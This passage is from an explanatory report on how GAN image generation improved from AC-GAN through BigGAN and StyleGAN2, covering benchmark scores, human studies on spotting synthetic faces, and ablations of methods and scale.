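The second series has more numbers, but its pictures are less impressive. Radford and colleagues called the first GAN's natural images "noisy and incomprehensible", and their own work on ImageNet used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. All the scores in the next table are for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels.

| Model | Date | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN (re-run) | October 2016 | 28.5 | – |
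| Spectral normalisation with projection | February 2018 | 36.8 | 27.6 |
| Self-attention GAN | May 2018 | 52.5 | 18.7 |
| BigGAN, no truncation | September 2018 | 98.8 | 8.7 |
| BigGAN, truncated | September 2018 | 166.3 | 9.6 |
| BigGAN-deep, no truncation | later revision | 124.5 | 5.7 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncated | later revision | 166.5 | 7.4 |

AC-GAN was the first GAN to produce pictures of this size for all thousand ImageNet classes. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) trained a hundred separate models on ten classes each, because quality fell when one model was trained on more classes. The paper opens with quite recognisable pictures of a butterfly, a goldfinch, a daisy, a wading bird and a whale. The researchers say in the caption that they chose these classes to highlight the model's success and that they are not representative.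 Across all classes, an image classifier recognised 10.1% of the pictures as the intended object, compared with 81% of real photographs of the same size. For most classes, then, a typical picture had roughly the right colours and textures but no identifiable object.

Odena and colleagues were more optimistic about variety, reporting that 84.7% of the classes had diversity comparable to real data. But their test was not demanding, because a class passed if its pictures varied more than those of the least varied real class. The average similarity between two generated pictures of the same class was 0.18, compared with 0.05 for real photographs, on a scale where 1 means identical.

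The Inception Score of 28.5 that later papers quote for AC-GAN comes from *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (Miyato and Koyama, 2018), which re-ran the method with a single model for all thousand classes instead of those hundred models. Miyato and Koyama reported the peak score, reached after 80,000 of a planned 450,000 training steps, because training then collapsed until the model generated only one image for most classes. Their own model scored only slightly higher, 29.7 after the full 450,000 steps. The difference was much larger in FID, where lower is better. Calculated separately within each class, it averaged 103 for their model and 260 for AC-GAN. Longer training raised their model's Inception Score to 36.8 and lowered its within-class FID to 92.

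Their model relied on spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator can react to small changes in an image. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, published the same month, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) said they believed they were the first to get "decent images" from ImageNet with a single generator and discriminator. Progressive GAN's megapixel images of celebrities had appeared four months earlier.

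Oceans, skies and landscapes looked good, but dogs still often had realistic fur and no clearly separate feet. In *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the networks were good at local texture but bad at relating distant parts of a picture. They added a mechanism that connects those parts directly, and some of the resulting dogs had distinct legs. The gains were largest for classes with a definite shape, such as goldfish and Saint Bernards, and smaller for stone walls and valleys. Overall, the Inception Score rose from 36.8 to 52.5, and FID fell from 27.6 to 18.7.

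Four months later, Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan described BigGAN in *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis*. The abstract reports that the Inception Score rose from 52.5 to 166.5 and FID fell from 18.65 to 7.4. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the new ones depend on truncation, which the self-attention GAN's scores did not use. The new scores also belong to BigGAN-deep, a version four times deeper that the researchers added when they revised the paper. Brock and colleagues set the truncation so that the Inception Score would equal that of real photographs, about 166 for images of this size. The close match in recognisability was therefore a result of the setting they chose.

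Without truncation in either model, the original BigGAN nearly doubled the previous Inception Score, to 98.8, and cut the previous FID by more than half, to 8.7. This improvement took four months and is still the largest in the ImageNet series.

The best BigGAN pictures, such as close-ups of dogs, look like photographs. Brock and colleagues explained that the model generated dogs well because they are common in ImageNet and people recognise them largely by texture. It did badly with crowds, which are rarer and depend on large-scale structure, and also had trouble with human faces that were not centred and aligned. In partly trained models, the researchers saw a new fault they called class leakage, where a picture of one kind of object has features of another. They found no sign that the generator was copying its training photographs, since the ones nearest to its pictures were visibly different.

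More variety made the task harder again. When Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on 292 million photographs from a private Google collection, its best FID without truncation was 13.75, while real photographs scored 1.94. They calculated both scores with a different classifier, so the two can be compared only with each other.

### Two series, two different paces

GAN images of ImageNet classes were clearly behind generated faces in quality, though whether they improved more slowly depends on the measure. Generated portraits reached a million pixels in October 2017. At that time, the best published GAN for all of ImageNet was still a set of a hundred small models, and only about 10% of its images were recognized as the intended class. BigGAN later produced images up to 512 pixels on a side, but its images of many classes were still obviously wrong.

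ImageNet images improved faster than faces in 2018. FID on ImageNet fell from 27.6 to 8.7 between February and September. Because FID is a squared distance, this shortened the distance itself by about 44%. Faces took 26 months to improve by a similar proportion. This does not show that ImageNet was the easier problem, because a generator that starts far from the real photographs has more room for easy gains. But the well-known row of faces illustrates a period of rapid progress with the subject where measured progress was less abrupt.

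By late 2018, GANs had become very good at one kind of photograph of people, the portrait. One GAN could draw a studio-quality head and shoulders, but BigGAN, which was trained on far more varied pictures, could not reliably draw a face in a crowd.

### What people could tell

Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) ran the first formal test of whether people could tell generated images from real ones, in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*. The paper introduced LAPGAN, which makes a small picture first and then adds detail in stages. Fifteen volunteers saw real CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with generated pictures, each for between a twentieth of a second and two seconds. They took about 40% of LAPGAN's pictures for real, compared with about 10% of those from a GAN of the original type and more than 90% of the real photographs. The pictures were only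 32 pixels wide, and even real photographs can be hard to make out at that size. A few months later, Radford and colleagues wrote that the objects in LAPGAN's pictures looked "wobbly".

For faces, the HYPE test gives the best comparison between models, because Zhou and colleagues used the same procedure throughout. They ran the untimed version on four generators of celebrity faces only 64 pixels wide. The judges' error rate was 3.8% for WGAN-GP and 10.0% for BEGAN, both from 2017, so these models rarely fooled them. The rate was 40.3% for Progressive GAN and 50.7% for StyleGAN with truncation, which is about what guessing would produce.

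StyleGAN did much worse at full size, where judges were wrong only 27.6% of the time on FFHQ portraits, even with truncation. Faces that were impossible to tell from photographs as thumbnails were still fairly easy for an alert judge to identify when enlarged. The judges did better still on BigGAN's objects, and were wrong about a fifth of the time on lemons, libraries and Samoyed dogs, but less than a tenth of the time on French horns and baseball players.

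StyleGAN2 then produced large portraits that people could tell from real photos only about as well as chance. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) matched 400 StyleGAN2 faces with 400 real ones of similar age, sex, race and general appearance. Each of 315 online participants saw 128 of the faces, one at a time, and judged whether each was real. They were right 48.2% of the time. A second group of 219 people first learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and then got feedback after every answer. They were right 59.0% of the time and did no better in the second half of the session than in the first. A third group rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

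The table puts these results on one scale. The d-prime values assume that judges had no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", except for the values that Nightingale and Farid calculated themselves.

| Faces | Width in pixels | Judges | Accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 64 | Screened and paid for accuracy | 60% | 0.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | 64 | Screened and paid for accuracy | 49% | 0.0 |
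| StyleGAN | 1,024 | Screened and paid for accuracy | 81% | 1.8 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | 1,024 | Screened and paid for accuracy | 72% | 1.2 |
| StyleGAN2, chosen faces | 1,024 | Online participants | 48% | −0.1 |
| StyleGAN2, chosen faces | 1,024 | Online participants after training | 59% | 0.5 |

The fall in accuracy from 72% to 48% partly reflects differences in how the studies were run. Nightingale and Farid chose faces with plain backgrounds and no obvious defects, which excluded the mistakes that give many GAN portraits away. Their first group also took no entry test and got no feedback. The second group was tested under conditions closer to those of the HYPE judges, and its 59% is still well below 72%. StyleGAN2 faces were therefore probably harder to spot, though by less than the fall to 48% suggests.

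People did a little better in another test of StyleGAN2. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023), in *Testing human ability to detect 'deepfake' images of human faces*, showed each of 280 people 20 pictures from a pool of 50 generated and 50 real faces. Overall accuracy was 62%, and advice on what to look for did not significantly help. Accuracy varied widely by picture, from 30% for some to 85% for others, and the majority was wrong about one picture in five.

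Accuracy near 50% can mean that people see no difference between real and synthetic faces, or that they see one and misread it. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of misreading. In the study, 124 white adults viewed white faces from Nightingale and Farid's collection and judged 66% of the synthetic faces to be human but only 51% of the real ones, a d-prime of about −0.4. If the two sets had looked the same, those rates would have been equal. The synthetic faces were more average and better proportioned, and participants took those qualities as signs of a real person.

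### People who are unusually good with faces

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, are better at spotting fakes. They tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 people of ordinary ability on faces from StyleGAN3, Nvidia's 2021 successor to StyleGAN2. Without training, ordinary participants picked out 31% of the fakes and super-recognisers 41%. Among other participants who had first spent about five minutes learning to look for faults such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, the figures were 51% and 64%.

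Training helped super-recognisers and the other participants by a similar amount. If super-recognisers had only been better at noticing stray teeth, a lesson about teeth should have helped them less than the others, so Gray and colleagues concluded that they were using some other cue. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn and colleagues (2026) tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people after removing pictures with obvious flaws. The ordinary participants did barely better than chance, and the super-recognisers did slightly better than them. The super-recognisers seemed to be sensitive to how average the synthetic faces were, which may be the cue they were using in the earlier study. The same quality had misled participants in the 2023 study.

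Portraits may no longer be the hardest images to judge. Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 players of an online quiz with pictures from several kinds of generator. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best on human portraits and worst on landscapes, whereas one would expect the reverse from the GAN years, when portraits were the showpiece. But the quiz mixed generators and subjects, so it can't show whether newer portraits are less convincing than StyleGAN2's.

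### When the 2018 claim became true

In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems could make images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs". The newest face they showed came from Progressive GAN, whose developers had written four months earlier that true photorealism was a long way off. The claim was wrong for images in general, since the best ImageNet generator that month still produced images of dogs without proper feet.

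The date when GAN-generated faces became indistinguishable from photographs depends on the size of the picture. Progressive GAN's thumbnails fooled careful judges 40% of the time, so it is defensible to call profile pictures from 2018 nearly indistinguishable. StyleGAN removed the remaining difference at that size in December 2018. For large portraits, the best date is December 2019, when StyleGAN2 was released, and only if someone has first discarded the obvious failures. Nightingale and Farid published the first direct evidence for that date in 2022.

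## Which changes of method made the images better

Between the first GAN faces and StyleGAN2, researchers changed the design of both networks, the formula used to train them and the order in which they learned. The final scores measure whole systems, so they can't show which changes mattered. To find out, researchers run ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time and measure the result again. Detailed ablations of these models begin in 2017. The evidence for the two main advances of 2015 is more limited, and consists mostly of the researchers' own accounts of what had failed and comparisons between complete systems.

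### LAPGAN: a small picture first, then the detail

The original GAN could manage small pictures such as handwritten digits but not large ones. Denton and colleagues divided the work among several GANs. Their system, LAPGAN, makes a picture in stages:

1. An ordinary GAN makes a picture 8 pixels wide.
2. A fixed rule enlarges it, which leaves it blurred.
3. A second generator takes the blurred picture and some fresh random numbers, and produces the missing detail.
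4. The system adds this detail to the blurred picture, then repeats the process at the next size.

For CIFAR-10, the widths were 8, 14 and 28 pixels. To get examples of real detail, the researchers shrank each photograph, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original. At each size, a discriminator received a blurred picture with either real or generated detail and estimated whether the detail was real.

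LAPGAN trained a separate generator and discriminator for each image size, which made each step easier, but no discriminator compared a finished picture with a photograph. Each generator after the first learned to add detail to blurred photographs, yet when making new images it had to work from the previous generator's output, including any faults. Radford and colleagues attributed the wobbly look of LAPGAN's objects to noise from chaining several models together.

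In the human test, people took LAPGAN's pictures for real about four times as often as a single GAN's. That result is for the whole system of several network pairs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of working from coarse to fine. LAPGAN's most complex pictures, of towers, bedrooms and churches, each started from a real photograph that the researchers had shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, so the generators did not have to produce the rough layout.

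### The DCGAN recipe

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across a picture and applies the same weights everywhere, so it can recognise or draw a pattern in any position. Image recognition already relied on such layers, but attempts to use them to scale up GANs had failed. Radford and colleagues had trouble too when they tried standard designs. After a long search they found a family of networks, DCGAN, that trained steadily on several image collections. The recipe was:

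- Let both networks learn how to enlarge or shrink a picture, instead of using a fixed rule.
- Use convolutional layers throughout, except where the latent vector enters the generator and where the discriminator produces its estimate.
- Apply batch normalisation, which rescales the signals entering each unit so that across a batch of images they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- In the generator, set negative signals to zero. In the discriminator, reduce them to a fifth of their strength.

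Deep generators needed batch normalisation to start learning. Without it, they could produce the same output for every latent vector. But when Radford and colleagues applied it to every layer, training oscillated, so they left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first. They also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from the recommended 0.001 to 0.0002. They lowered momentum, which carries part of earlier adjustments into the next one, from 0.9 to 0.5.

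Two later papers tested parts of the recipe. In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou removed batch normalisation from a DCGAN generator and simplified its layers. With standard training, the generator learned nothing. But the simplification also removed about nine tenths of its parameters, so the missing normalisation may not be the only cause of the failure.

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained 200 variants of DCGAN on ImageNet pictures 32 pixels wide, randomly choosing each variant's depth, width, normalisation and activation function. DCGAN itself got an Inception Score of 7.24, but with standard training only 6 of the 200 variants scored above 7, so most of these changes made the results worse.

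### The Wasserstein distance

A discriminator that separates real from fake perfectly gives the generator no useful correction. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated this with two parallel lines. Points on a vertical line at x = 0 stand in for the real images, and points on a line at x = θ stand in for the generated ones, so the generator only has to bring θ to zero. With the best possible discriminator, the original GAN formula in effect measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends on how much the two sets overlap. The lines do not overlap unless θ is zero, so the divergence is log 2 whether θ is 1 or 0.01, and the generator gets no signal that it is getting closer.

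The Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to move one set onto the other, counting both how much has to move and how far. In the example it equals the gap between the lines, so it falls steadily as they approach. For images it is too hard to calculate directly, but a network can estimate it:

W = max over f of ( E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))] )

Here f is the critic, a network that replaces the discriminator. It gives each picture a score, which can be any number, and training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated pictures. The formula limits the critic's slope, so the scores of two pictures may differ by no more than the distance between the pictures. In the example with two lines, the critic f = −x satisfies this limit and gives real points 0 and generated points −θ. The gap between the averages is therefore θ, the correct distance.

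Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by clipping each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update. They called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it, but it was simple and worked well enough. In tests on pictures of bedrooms, a DCGAN generator gave good results with both standard training and the new method. A generator without batch normalisation produced bedrooms only with the new method. A generator without convolutional layers showed mode collapse under standard training and did better with the new method. The Wasserstein distance made training more tolerant of poor designs, but did not clearly improve the pictures from a design that already worked.

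### Better ways to limit the slope

Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipping pushed weights towards the two ends of the permitted range and left the critic using very simple functions. In a 12-layer critic, the corrections grew or shrank exponentially from one layer to the next. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty:

1. Blend a real picture and a generated one in random proportions.
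2. Measure the slope of the critic's score at the blend, which is how fast the score changes as the picture changes.
3. Add 10 × (slope − 1)² to the quantity that the critic is trying to minimise.

A slope of 1 adds no penalty, and a slope of 3 adds a penalty of 40. When the researchers trained the same 200 variants of DCGAN with each method, 109 had an Inception Score above 7 with the penalty, compared with 6 under standard training. The researchers had chosen the range of designs to show where their method succeeded, and warned that it was not a representative sample. No variant scored above 9 with either method.

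For the same network design, training with the gradient penalty took longer than standard training and gave images of about the same quality. The penalty mainly helped by letting researchers train designs that would otherwise have failed. One was a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained with the gradient penalty got an Inception Score of 7.86, while the published score for DCGAN was 6.16.

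Miyato and colleagues built the limit into the discriminator's layers with spectral normalisation. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The spectral norm, σ(W), is the most that this matrix can stretch any input. Dividing every weight by σ(W) lowers that maximum to 1, so a stack of such layers can't stretch an input by more than a factor of 1 either. If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, normalisation changes these factors to 1 and about 0.17, so the second direction keeps its relative strength. Clipping tended to leave only a few directions with much strength, so the discriminator compared real and generated pictures on only a few features.

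"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" compared methods on CIFAR-10 using the same network design and GAN formula, with the best training settings for each method. FID (lower is better) was 42.6 with weight clipping, 37.7 with a gradient penalty and 29.3 with spectral normalisation. An older method called orthonormal regularisation, which pushes every stretching factor towards 1, did just as well, at 29.0. On ImageNet, spectral normalisation kept improving after the score for orthonormal regularisation levelled off at about 20,000 steps, while GANs without normalisation collapsed at the start of training.

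### Self-attention for distant parts of a picture

Even after training became stable, GANs still drew dogs without proper feet. A convolutional layer covers only a small neighbourhood, so information about one leg has to pass through several layers before it can affect another leg across the picture. The self-attention layer that Zhang and colleagues added lets distant parts of the image affect each other directly.

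For each location, the layer compares the features there with those at every location and computes a score for each pair. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer uses these weights to average the features from the whole picture, multiplies the average by a number γ, and adds the result to the original features. Training starts with γ at zero, so the network first learns local patterns and then gradually makes use of distant ones.

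A new layer also adds parameters, which alone might improve the images. The researchers therefore compared the new layer with a residual block that had the same number of parameters. The table gives the FID for each at every position tested in the network. With neither, the FID was 22.96.

| Size of the feature grid | With self-attention | With a residual block |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 22.98 | 42.13 |
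| 16 × 16 | 22.14 | 22.40 |
| 32 × 32 | 18.28 | 27.33 |
| 64 × 64 | 18.65 | 28.82 |

Self-attention helped only on the larger grids, where a convolutional layer covers a smaller part of the picture. On an 8 by 8 grid, a convolutional layer already covers much of the picture, so self-attention had little to add. Adding residual blocks instead mostly made the images worse, which is good evidence that the improvement from self-attention did not come from extra parameters.

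Attention accounted for only about half of the improvement over the previous ImageNet record. FID fell from 27.6 to 18.7, but the new network without attention had already reached 23.0. The rest of the improvement came from other differences between the models, including two changes to training. Zhang and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to the generator as well as the discriminator, and they gave the discriminator a learning rate four times as high as the generator's. When both networks got equal numbers of updates, a version without these two changes collapsed early. With the extra normalisation alone, quality began to fall after 260,000 steps, but with both changes it held up for a million steps.

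### Why large pictures were hard

All of these ImageNet pictures were only 128 pixels wide. In the Progressive GAN paper, Karras and colleagues gave two reasons why larger ones were difficult. The first was that extra detail makes fakes easier to spot, because a discriminator needs to find only one consistent mistake in the skin, hair or background, at any scale. When it can easily tell real pictures from fakes, the corrections it passes back to the generator may point in more or less random directions. The second was that fewer large pictures fit in a graphics processor's memory at once, so each adjustment has to rely on a smaller batch, which makes training less stable.

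Their solution was to start with tiny pictures and enlarge both networks during training:

1. Train a small generator and discriminator on faces of 4 by 4 pixels.
2. After the discriminator has seen 800,000 photographs, add layers to both networks for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. Fade the new layers in gradually. The generator's output is (1 − α) times the old picture, enlarged, plus α times the picture from the new layers. Over the next 800,000 photographs, α rises from 0 to 1. Blend the real photographs between the two sizes in the same way.
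4. Train for another 800,000 photographs, then double the size again.

The image width doubles eight times, from 4 to 1,024 pixels. At 4 by 4, a portrait is sixteen coloured squares, which a new generator can soon imitate well enough to get useful corrections. By the time the networks have to handle pores and eyelashes, the generator already makes plausible faces at half the width, so it mainly has to learn the missing detail. All the layers keep learning throughout. Unlike LAPGAN, the system has only one generator and one discriminator, and by the end the discriminator judges the whole finished picture.

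Growing the networks also saved time, because the early stages needed little computation. The team's system processed about 6.4 million photographs in 96 hours, and they estimated that the same number would have taken about 520 hours if the networks had been full size from the start.

### What each part of Progressive GAN contributed

Karras and colleagues made three other changes to keep training stable. They gave the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in each batch varied, so that it could detect when the generator kept producing similar pictures. They rescaled the weights so that all layers learned at a similar speed. They also rescaled the generator's signals at each location to a fixed overall strength, because competition between the two networks could make signals grow out of control.

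The ablation used pictures 128 pixels wide. Its measure of quality was an approximate Wasserstein distance between small patches cut from real pictures and from generated ones at four scales, where lower is better. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: gradient penalty | 9.28 | 11.25 |
| Progressive growing | 4.28 | 7.60 |
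| Batches of 16 pictures instead of 64 | 46.23 | 49.52 |
| New training settings, without batch or layer normalisation | 8.07 | 6.54 |
| Variation within the batch shown to the discriminator | 7.04 | 6.48 |
| Equal learning speed | 4.39 | 4.02 |
| Fixed signal strength | 3.56 | 4.01 |
| Full-size network and longer training | 2.96 | 3.31 |

For faces, the distance fell by 6.32, from 9.28 to 2.96. Progressive growing accounted for 5.00 of this, or 79%, the next five rows together for 11%, and the larger network and longer training in the last row for 9%. For bedrooms, the corresponding shares were 46%, 45% and 9%. So even within one paper, progressive growing's share of the improvement depended on the subject of the images.

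The five middle rows have to be judged together because the first change, smaller batches, made the distance for faces more than ten times as large. The new training settings then lowered it by 38 points, which undid most of the increase. The researchers introduced small batches because pictures 1,024 pixels wide would not otherwise fit in memory; pictures 128 pixels wide did not need them. Most of the later changes made up for the harm from small batches, and for faces, the result after "equal learning speed" was no better than with progressive growing alone and large batches. The later changes mattered because they made it possible to train on large pictures.

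The team also tried minibatch discrimination, a method from 2016, before choosing their own simpler way to show the discriminator how varied a batch was. In the ablation, minibatch discrimination worsened the distance for faces from 8.07 to 9.84, which the team found somewhat surprising.

### StyleGAN's new generator

StyleGAN kept progressive growing and the same discriminator design but had a new generator, meant to be easier to understand and control. In most earlier GANs, the latent vector entered only at the first layer. Karras and colleagues saw two problems with this.

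One problem was that latent vectors follow a fixed distribution, which may not match the distribution of features in the photographs. If a collection contains no long-haired men, for example, the generator has to distort its mapping from vectors to faces to avoid that combination, so sex and hair length become entangled. The other problem was that the generator had to derive random details, such as the position of each hair, from the same vector that described the whole face. This used up capacity and could leave repeated patterns.

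The new generator works like this:

1. A mapping network of eight layers turns the latent vector into another list of 512 numbers, called w. The values of w do not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping can undo some of the bending.
2. The part that draws the picture starts from a small block of numbers that training has set and that is the same for every picture.
3. At each layer, w determines a style, which consists of a scale and a shift for every feature map. A feature map is a grid that holds the strength of one feature at each location. The layer calculates each new value as scale × (old value − mean) / standard deviation + shift, using the mean and standard deviation of that map.
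4. Each layer also receives a grid of fresh random noise, which it can use for details such as hairs and pores.

The researchers tested what the styles did by copying some of them from one face to another. Styles from the earliest layers changed the pose, face shape and glasses, while those from the last layers mainly changed the colours. New noise moved individual hairs but did not change the person's identity. Without noise, the faces looked like paintings with few details.

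The ablation started from Progressive GAN and added one change at a time. Each share is a percentage of the total fall in FID for that collection, and a negative share means that the change raised FID.

| Change | FID on CelebA-HQ | Share | FID on FFHQ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: Progressive GAN | 7.79 | – | 8.04 | – |
| Tuning | 6.11 | 64% | 5.25 | 77% |
| Mapping network and styles | 5.34 | 29% | 4.85 | 11% |
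| Fixed starting block | 5.07 | 10% | 4.88 | −1% |
| Noise | 5.06 | 0% | 4.42 | 13% |
| Mixing styles in training | 5.17 | −4% | 4.40 | 1% |

Most of the improvement came before the new generator was added. The tuning step, which consisted of smoother enlarging and shrinking, longer training and better settings, accounted for 64% of the total fall in FID on CelebA-HQ. The figure on FFHQ was 77%, but there the step also included a new training formula, which was not used on CelebA-HQ. The new generator and the mixing of styles account for the rest. Using the square root of FID instead changes these shares only slightly.

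The noise seems to have been useless on CelebA-HQ but valuable on FFHQ. Both the faces and the training formulas differed between the two collections, so we can't tell from this ablation why the noise helped on only one.

FID for ordinary pictures also understates the benefit of some changes. In the last step, the team tried to make styles easier to combine by using two latent vectors instead of one for 90% of the pictures generated during training, switching from the first to the second at a random layer. This hardly affected FID for ordinary pictures, but it lowered FID from 17.41 to 9.03 for pictures that combined styles from four latent vectors.

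### How StyleGAN2 removed the blobs

The blobs in StyleGAN's pictures came from the way each layer applied its style. Karras and colleagues explained in the StyleGAN2 paper that dividing every feature map by its own standard deviation erases information about how strong the maps are relative to each other. They suspected that the generator had learned to get around this by producing a spike in one small area, which showed up in the picture as a blob. If most values in a map lie between −1 and 1 but a few are near 1,000, those few dominate the standard deviation, and the division makes all the other values tiny. The generator can therefore set the strength of the rest of the map by changing the size of the spike.

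The blobs disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation step, which supports the explanation that this step caused them. But the generator still needed some form of normalisation, because a style can make certain feature maps ten or more times stronger, and combining styles would then stop working. The researchers therefore based the correction on the weights instead of the picture, so a spike in the picture can't affect it. They multiplied each weight by the style's scale, calculated how strong the output would be for typical inputs, and divided the weights by that strength. For example, if a unit has two scaled weights of 3 and 4, the expected standard deviation of its output is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the weights become 0.6 and 0.8.

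In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang removed the blobs from the original StyleGAN in another way, by adding a new kind of normalisation layer.

The repair hardly changed FID. Two thirds of StyleGAN2's improvement in FID came from replacing progressive growing with new network designs, and most of the rest came from larger networks.

### Progressive growing turned out to be replaceable

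Karras and colleagues dropped progressive growing because they blamed it for teeth and eyes that stayed in place while a face moved. With this method, each image size served for a while during training as the final output, so the layers for that size had to produce the finest detail they could. The researchers believed this left too much fine detail in the middle layers and tied it to particular positions.

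They then compared several network designs without progressive growing. One new generator made a picture at every size and added them together, which resembles LAPGAN but with a single discriminator. They called the links that carry these pictures skip connections. One of the new discriminators was a residual network. This is the FID on FFHQ for four of the combinations:

| Generator | Original discriminator | Residual discriminator |
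|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.32 | 3.58 |
| With skip connections | 4.33 | 3.31 |

FID had been 4.34 with the original designs and progressive growing. Removing progressive growing, which had brought 79% of the improvement for faces in 2017, therefore made no real difference to FID two years later. However, small changes to the latent vector now altered the pictures about twice as much, which the researchers associated with worse-formed images. Skip connections in the generator reversed this increase.

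These four results also show that a change's share of the total improvement can mislead, because it can depend on the order in which changes are added. Skip connections did not improve FID with the original discriminator but lowered it by 0.27 with the residual discriminator. They would therefore account for none of the improvement in an ablation that added them first, and about a quarter in one that added them second. The tables for Progressive GAN and StyleGAN each follow a single order, so the shares calculated from them might also have been different in another order.

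Even without progressive growing, the new generator still learned from coarse to fine, although nothing in its design forced this order. The team measured how much each resolution contributed to the final image and found that the low resolutions dominated early in training and the higher ones took over later. But the highest-resolution layers contributed less than expected, and the portraits looked more like sharpened 512-pixel-wide images than true 1,024-pixel ones. Doubling the number of feature maps in the higher-resolution layers largely corrected this and lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.84.

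### What remained unexplained

Researchers often found that a change worked before they knew why, and some of their explanations did not last. Batch normalisation, which was critical to DCGAN, was meant to stop the distribution of a layer's inputs from shifting during training. The Progressive GAN team saw no sign of such shifts in GANs. They thought batch normalisation helped instead by stopping signals from growing out of control, and replaced it with simpler methods.

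The spike explains how the blobs formed, but a discriminator that compares generated portraits with photographs should have learned to reject faces with these droplet-like marks. Karras and colleagues called its failure to do so puzzling. They also had only a hypothesis for why generators that respond smoothly to changes in the latent vector make better-formed images.

The ablations compare GANs with other GANs, so they can't show why GANs succeeded with photographs when Boltzmann machines had not. Denton and colleagues noted in 2015 that Boltzmann machines and several other methods had produced convincing pictures only when trained on simple image collections, possibly because they were hard to train. Goodfellow recalled that the two processes in Boltzmann training fell out of step on colour photographs, which fits this explanation, but GANs also have to keep two processes in step. The first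 GAN also produced poor photographs, so the adversarial game can't have been enough on its own. Convolutional layers, limits on the discriminator and coarse-to-fine training all helped later, but none accounts for the difference alone.

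## How much was due to computing power, data and effort

New methods often arrived together with more computing power or better photographs, which makes it hard to divide the credit. For example, most of StyleGAN's improvement in FID came from a tuning step that, on FFHQ, combined a new training formula with about twice as much training: the discriminator saw 25 million photographs instead of 12 million. Karras and colleagues trained for longer because FID kept falling for considerably longer with the new formula than with the old one. The formula needed the extra computing to give its full benefit, so there is no single right way to split the gain between them.

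### BigGAN's larger batches and wider networks

BigGAN is the best-documented case of improvement through scale. Brock and colleagues started from the self-attention GAN and first enlarged the training batches. Next they made every layer 50% wider, roughly doubling the number of parameters. They also made three smaller changes to the design. All the generator's layers now shared one description of the object class, the latent vector fed into several layers instead of one, and a penalty on the generator's weights made it more tolerant of truncation. These are the results on ImageNet at 128 pixels, without truncation:

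| Model | Batch size | Parameters (millions) | FID | Inception Score | Steps before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention GAN | 256 | 81.5 | 18.7 | 52.5 | Stable for 1,000,000 |
| Larger batches | 512 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 58.8 | Stable for 1,000,000 |
| Larger batches | 1,024 | 81.5 | 14.9 | 63.0 | Stable for 1,000,000 |
| Larger batches | 2,048 | 81.5 | 12.4 | 76.9 | 732,000 |
| Wider layers | 2,048 | 173.5 | 9.5 | 93.0 | 295,000 |
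| Wider layers, new design | 2,048 | 158.3 | 8.5 | 99.3 | 165,000 |
| Original width, new design | 2,048 | 71.3 | 10.5 | 86.9 | 371,000 |

FID fell by 10.1 points between the self-attention GAN and the wide network with the new design. Larger batches account for 62% of that, wider layers for 28% and the design changes for 10%. But if the design changes had come before the wider layers, those two would have accounted for 19% each. The share for batches is also uncertain, because the self-attention GAN's scores come from its own developers, and Brock and colleagues also changed other settings, including the learning rates and the number of discriminator updates. Some of the first drop, from 18.7 to 15.3, may be due to those settings.

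Brock and colleagues guessed that large batches help because each one covers more kinds of images, which gives both networks better corrections. Odena still included the effect of batch size in his April 2019 list of open questions about GANs. Large batches were not necessary for every subject, since Karras and colleagues trained Progressive GAN on megapixel portraits with batches of three images.

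Total computing grew less than batch size did. The full BigGAN used batches eight times as large as the self-attention GAN's, but its training collapsed after about a sixth as many steps. Counting one batch per step, it had processed only about a third more images, although each took more computing because the network was wider. Much of the hardware's benefit therefore came from processing 2,048 images at once.

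Scale explains less of the abstract's reported increase in Inception Score, from 52.5 to 166.5. Larger batches and wider layers together account for about 35% of it, and the three design changes for 6%. Another 22% came from the deeper version, BigGAN-deep, which had 85 million parameters, about half as many as the original. Making the original design deeper had not helped at first, and the team needed a different kind of block to benefit from depth. The remaining 37% came from truncation, which requires no further training.

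### The same design on 292 million photographs

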